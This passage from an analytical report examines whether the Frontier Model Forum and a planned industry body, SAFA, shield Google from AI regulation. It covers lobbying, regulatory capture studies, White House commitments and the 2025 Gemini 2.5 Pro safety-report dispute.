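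Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The article's sources were unnamed people familiar with the plan, so these details are less certain than OpenAI's confirmation that the companies were working together.

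李 lists four main tasks for SAFA:

- to support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- to specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments;
- to certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted SAFA to add tests, but they had not settled how the two would divide the work.

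Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they reached its thresholds. Hassabis had wanted open and closed models to face the same tests and open-source representatives to have seats on the board. It is unclear whether SAFA will do either.

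The group had discussed well-known outsiders for the leading posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Independent leaders could give SAFA more distance from the companies than the Forum has, but their independence would still depend on who could dismiss them and who controlled the budget.

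### How the Forum, FINRA and SAFA compare

The companies based SAFA on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, and funds itself through member fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry representatives, which the Council on Foreign Relations considers a useful but imperfect safeguard.

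| | Forum | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Staff and member companies write guidance that binds nobody | FINRA, generally with the SEC's approval | SAFA would set standards; the procedure is not public |
| Who must join? | Nobody | Almost every US brokerage firm that deals with the public | Undecided, and no law requires any company to join |
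| Who can punish? | Nobody, under its published rules | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms and individuals | The companies have not set out any powers |
| Who supervises it? | A board of company representatives | The SEC | No government agency; its board is undecided |

Under the reported plan, SAFA would do many tasks similar to FINRA's, but the two differ mainly in what happens to a firm that refuses to obey. A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally cannot go on dealing with the public, because US law requires membership. No such law backs SAFA, so if it expelled Google, Google could still release its next Gemini model. SAFA's members could agree by contract to pay fines or delay a release, but a company that disliked those terms could decline to join.

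SAFA would still be more ambitious than the Forum, because it would decide which models need testing and who is qualified to audit them. Those decisions could become important in law, because two of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations to assess models. If Congress passed either bill, regulators would need criteria for choosing these organisations, which SAFA's certification scheme might supply. Company practice could then become law through SAFA instead of the Forum.

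### The White House's audit deadlines

While the three companies planned SAFA, the White House negotiated a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the end of September 2026, promising internal controls, independent audits and reviews by a committee of each company's board. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

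In December the administration published dates for these promises. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board committee review. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

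Google will therefore probably choose its first auditor under this agreement before SAFA can certify any. As of early December, the three companies did not appear to have announced SAFA's launch, leaders or membership rules. The September report remains the most detailed account of the plan.

### Microsoft's absence

Microsoft helped found the Forum but is not among the three companies planning SAFA. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon, another Forum member, signed the White House agreement. Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal in July, when it still included federal oversight. On 14 September, the day before OpenAI confirmed the joint work, he wrote that a few entities must not control AI governance and that countries, academia and the wider industry needed broad representation. He also announced that Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its models and invite public comments.

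In October, Microsoft president Brad Smith called for global regulation, including incident reports and an emergency brake for AI developers. He complained that AI has fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). Microsoft has not said publicly whether it was invited to join SAFA or would want to. Its statements don't rule out joining a broader body, but they emphasize public rules more than the reported plan for SAFA does.

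## Has the Forum shielded Google from regulation?

No public evidence shows that the Forum has stopped or delayed a law that would have bound Google. The EU, California and New York have all passed rules for frontier models since the Forum began. Critics have a stronger case when they complain that nobody enforces the companies' promises, and the best-documented example is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

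### Who makes the charge

Objections to the Forum began the day it launched. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government representing the people, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, mocked the Forum as a "self-regulatory AI industry club". When the companies announced the $10 million AI Safety Fund that October, Gizmodo called the amount "paltry" and dismissed the Fund as a way for them to carry on as before.

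The plan for SAFA revived the argument in September 2026. Stan reported that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders demanded "binding international safety rules" instead of voluntary industry standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

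Between them, the critics claim that industry bodies delay binding law, that the word "frontier" draws attention away from present harms, that shared standards burden smaller developers, and that nobody enforces anything.

### What counts as capture

Much of this criticism is about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favour the interests of the firms it is meant to regulate. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused that outcome. This excludes failed lobbying and industry advice that leads to a good law.

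The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked the ones they considered most important in AI.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy in 13. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about how much influence companies had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. The interviews are a small sample of expert opinion, so they can identify a plausible route to capture but can't establish that the Forum has used it.

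In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a harder line and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most frequent justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their count also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

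### Has the Forum delayed binding law?

The founders announced the Forum shortly before US and EU lawmakers were expected to push for binding rules that autumn, as CNN (2023) noted. The timing would suit companies that hoped to prevent legislation just as well as companies that expected it and wanted to prepare.

Since then, binding rules have advanced in some places and met resistance in others:

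| Date | Event | Effect on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Creates duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Stops a bill requiring precautions against catastrophic harm |
| July 2025 | The US Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill | Leaves states free to legislate |
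| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI rules | Puts pressure on states not to regulate |
| March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act | Adds a second state law with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's |

Google is large enough to fall under all three laws, so the Forum has at most partly shielded it from regulation. The Forum might still have weakened the laws, but that is much harder to test.

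The attempts to override state law are better evidence of industry resistance. Large technology companies heavily backed the proposed ban on state regulation, according to Minkin's lobbying analysis for Issue One, which campaigns on money in politics. Google itself had asked for federal preemption that March. But these efforts went through Congress and the White House, and there is no sign that the Forum took part.

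The Forum could more plausibly have helped its members through agenda-setting. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies' voluntary practices, such as the White House commitments, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want the law to adopt what they already do. They would then avoid new compliance costs, while competitors would have to catch up.

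California's SB 53 fits that description fairly well, since it lets developers write their own frameworks. This shows that the final text suits the companies' interests, not that the Forum caused it. Better evidence would be a draft from which legislators removed a duty because the Forum's guidance already covered it, but no such draft appears to have been found.

The evidence from Europe has a similar gap. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to narrow the AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Birhane and colleagues argue that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Companies can press for such changes on their own or through ordinary trade associations, so neither example shows that the Forum played a role.

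### Does the Forum lobby?

The Frontier Model Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying", but its website has a section for public comments, and Meserole has testified to Congress.

These activities are compatible under US law. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers many private contacts with officials on a client's behalf but excludes testimony given to a congressional committee for the public record and comments responding to an agency's public notice. The distinction has a practical purpose, since anyone can read and answer a public comment, while a private meeting may leave only a brief entry in a disclosure form.

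The Forum's work would count as lobbying under a broader definition. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, considers any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking to be lobbying (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). Meserole, for instance, asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, which would help the Forum's members. The Forum can therefore truthfully deny lobbying in the legal sense and still influence policy.

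Google does not need the Forum for lobbying. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million on federal lobbying in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to Raw Story. That is about five and a half times the Forum's operating revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025. If Google pays an equal sixth of the Forum's fees, Alphabet spent roughly $33 on lobbying for every dollar Google gave the Forum.

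Alphabet's lobbying spending has continued at a similar rate. It reported $4.13 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $5.3 million for the second, according to Issue One. These sums include lobbying on subjects other than AI, so they overstate its spending on AI policy. They also leave out state lobbying.

The difference in scale makes the Forum unlikely to be Google's main means of influence. The Forum and its members could still divide the work, with the Forum building a reputation for neutral expertise while the members and their trade associations argue against particular bills.

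### Does "frontier" distract from present harms?

When the Forum launched, Bender argued that the fear that "machines will come alive and take over" distracts people from data theft, surveillance and insecure work. The Forum's choice of subjects gives her argument some support. It concentrates on weapons and advanced cyber attacks, although the White House commitments that preceded it also covered bias, privacy and the protection of children.

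On the day the companies announced the Fund, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported finding more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a dark-web forum for child sexual abuse material, as Gizmodo noted. The Fund's first grants went to other problems, including biosafety and deception by AI.

An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that such a focus could help companies. If policymakers think mainly about text and image generation, they may overlook AI in policing, surveillance or the military. A company can then treat those uses as somebody else's responsibility.

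But a specialised body does not necessarily draw attention away from other subjects. Biological weapons and cyber attacks are also more concrete dangers than the machine takeover Bender had in mind. The EU's AI Act deals with both kinds of risk, since it aims to protect fundamental rights as well as safety. To show that the Forum has displaced work on present harms, critics would need an example of a privacy or labour measure that lost support or funding because of it. Public criticism so far has shown only that the Forum neglects these subjects.

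### Do shared standards burden smaller developers?

Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but complained about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Large companies can afford teams of lawyers and testers, so a rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small developers more. Open-weight developers, who let others download and run their models, have an additional problem because they cannot withdraw a model or update its safeguards once others have copies.

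The Forum's guidance has so far imposed little of this burden because it is voluntary. The laws in California and New York also spare smaller firms through a $500 million revenue threshold, which Rijo describes. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would escape their main duties even if it trained a frontier model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though it concedes that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One doubted that regulatory barriers mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

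In early 2024, another interviewee thought AI companies were not yet trying to keep competitors out through regulation because they had not successfully commercialised their products. That reason is much weaker now.

Smaller developers outside the Forum's information-sharing agreement face a more immediate disadvantage. They may have to discover for themselves, perhaps after an attack, weaknesses that members already know about. The planned trial with non-members could reduce this problem.

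### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google had made several promises to report on the safety of its models before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the White House commitments, it was to publish reports on major new models, including their safety tests and limitations. In Seoul in May 2024 it also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. The dispute over whether it kept these promises unfolded over five months in 2025:

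- **25 March:** Google released the model without a model card, the document in which it normally describes safety tests.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, explained that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. Google had by then opened the model to all its free users.
- **16 April:** Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety.
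- **28 April:** A 17-page document added details of specific evaluations. It mentioned external testers but did not name them.
- **29 August:** Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Its signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the outside testers and say when they did their testing.

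Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

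The complaint about timing depends partly on how one reads the pledges, which set no deadline for a report. Google did eventually publish one. Its defence that the model was experimental is less convincing, because it had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of people.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in April that Google had not answered direct questions about whether government institutes had evaluated the model. Google did not give a clear answer about the British institute until August. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* draws a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment but of explicitly breaking its promise to explain the role of governments.

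Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had not released one for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, concluded that lawmakers would have to enforce clear transparency requirements if such lapses continued.

The Forum had no published rule under which it could have penalised Google. California has since gone further than the voluntary pledges with SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model.

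### How well has Google kept its White House promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

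Google received credit for 23 of the 30 indicators, a score of 76.7%. It came third, behind OpenAI at 83.3% and Anthropic at 80.0%. The average was 53%. Google was one of only two companies to receive credit for empowering its trust and safety teams. It received no credit for sharing non-public information with the government, or for testing its models against every kind of risk listed in the commitments.

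The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped several of them earn the indicator for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points. The rest of the gap could exist because the Forum improves its members' behaviour, or because it admits companies that already publish more about safety, which its entry conditions make likely.

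These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company could protect its models well and lose points for keeping its methods private, or gain points for a policy it applies badly. The scores also predate the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. Wang and colleagues criticise the design of the commitments because the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them.

### The case for the Forum

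The best argument for the Forum is that governments need knowledge that its members have. Fagan pointed out at the launch that outsiders cannot know a model as well as the people who built it, and he expected regulators always to be behind. He still held policymakers, who alone can make binding rules, responsible for preventing undue influence. They can do that only if they have enough expertise of their own to recognise self-serving advice, which is why Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society.

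The Forum can also act sooner than a legislature. It began publishing its technical reports on safety frameworks in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and it can revise its jailbreak scale without a vote. But it isn't always quick. Its members needed about a year to work out their information-sharing agreement.

The Forum's information-sharing agreement may be its most useful contribution. If OpenAI discovers a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, Google benefits from hearing about it before attackers use it. A law can require both companies to report incidents to a government, but this would not necessarily get a technical warning from one company to the other in time. The Forum gives competitors an established channel and some legal protection for such exchanges.

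None of these benefits requires exempting companies from regulation. The Forum could share information about threats and write guidance while a public agency enforced the law.

### Would SAFA be a stronger shield?

SAFA makes this question more important because its founders want it to set standards and certify auditors. In July 2026, when Hassabis's original proposal still included federal oversight, the Council on Foreign Relations identified several weaknesses. It compared an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated. It recommended that only neutral funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could fund shared testing equipment.

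Companies currently decide for each release whether outsiders may test a model, and they impose non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh result. Federal oversight could have guaranteed access, but the plan reported in September includes no such oversight.

Altman defended cooperation among the companies as a way to "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". Competition gives each company a reason to hurry, and a common standard could reduce that pressure. Gomez objects that the same cooperation lets the largest companies set terms for everyone else. Broader membership and an independent board would partly address this objection, but the founders have not announced either.

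It is too early to say whether SAFA will delay legislation. The three companies turned to it after the White House failed to agree on a federal body, so it did not displace an existing regulator. A week after OpenAI confirmed the plan, 21 countries and the EU still called for international oversight of frontier AI. The charge would be much stronger if Google or its partners cited SAFA as a reason for Congress to reject the bills now before it.
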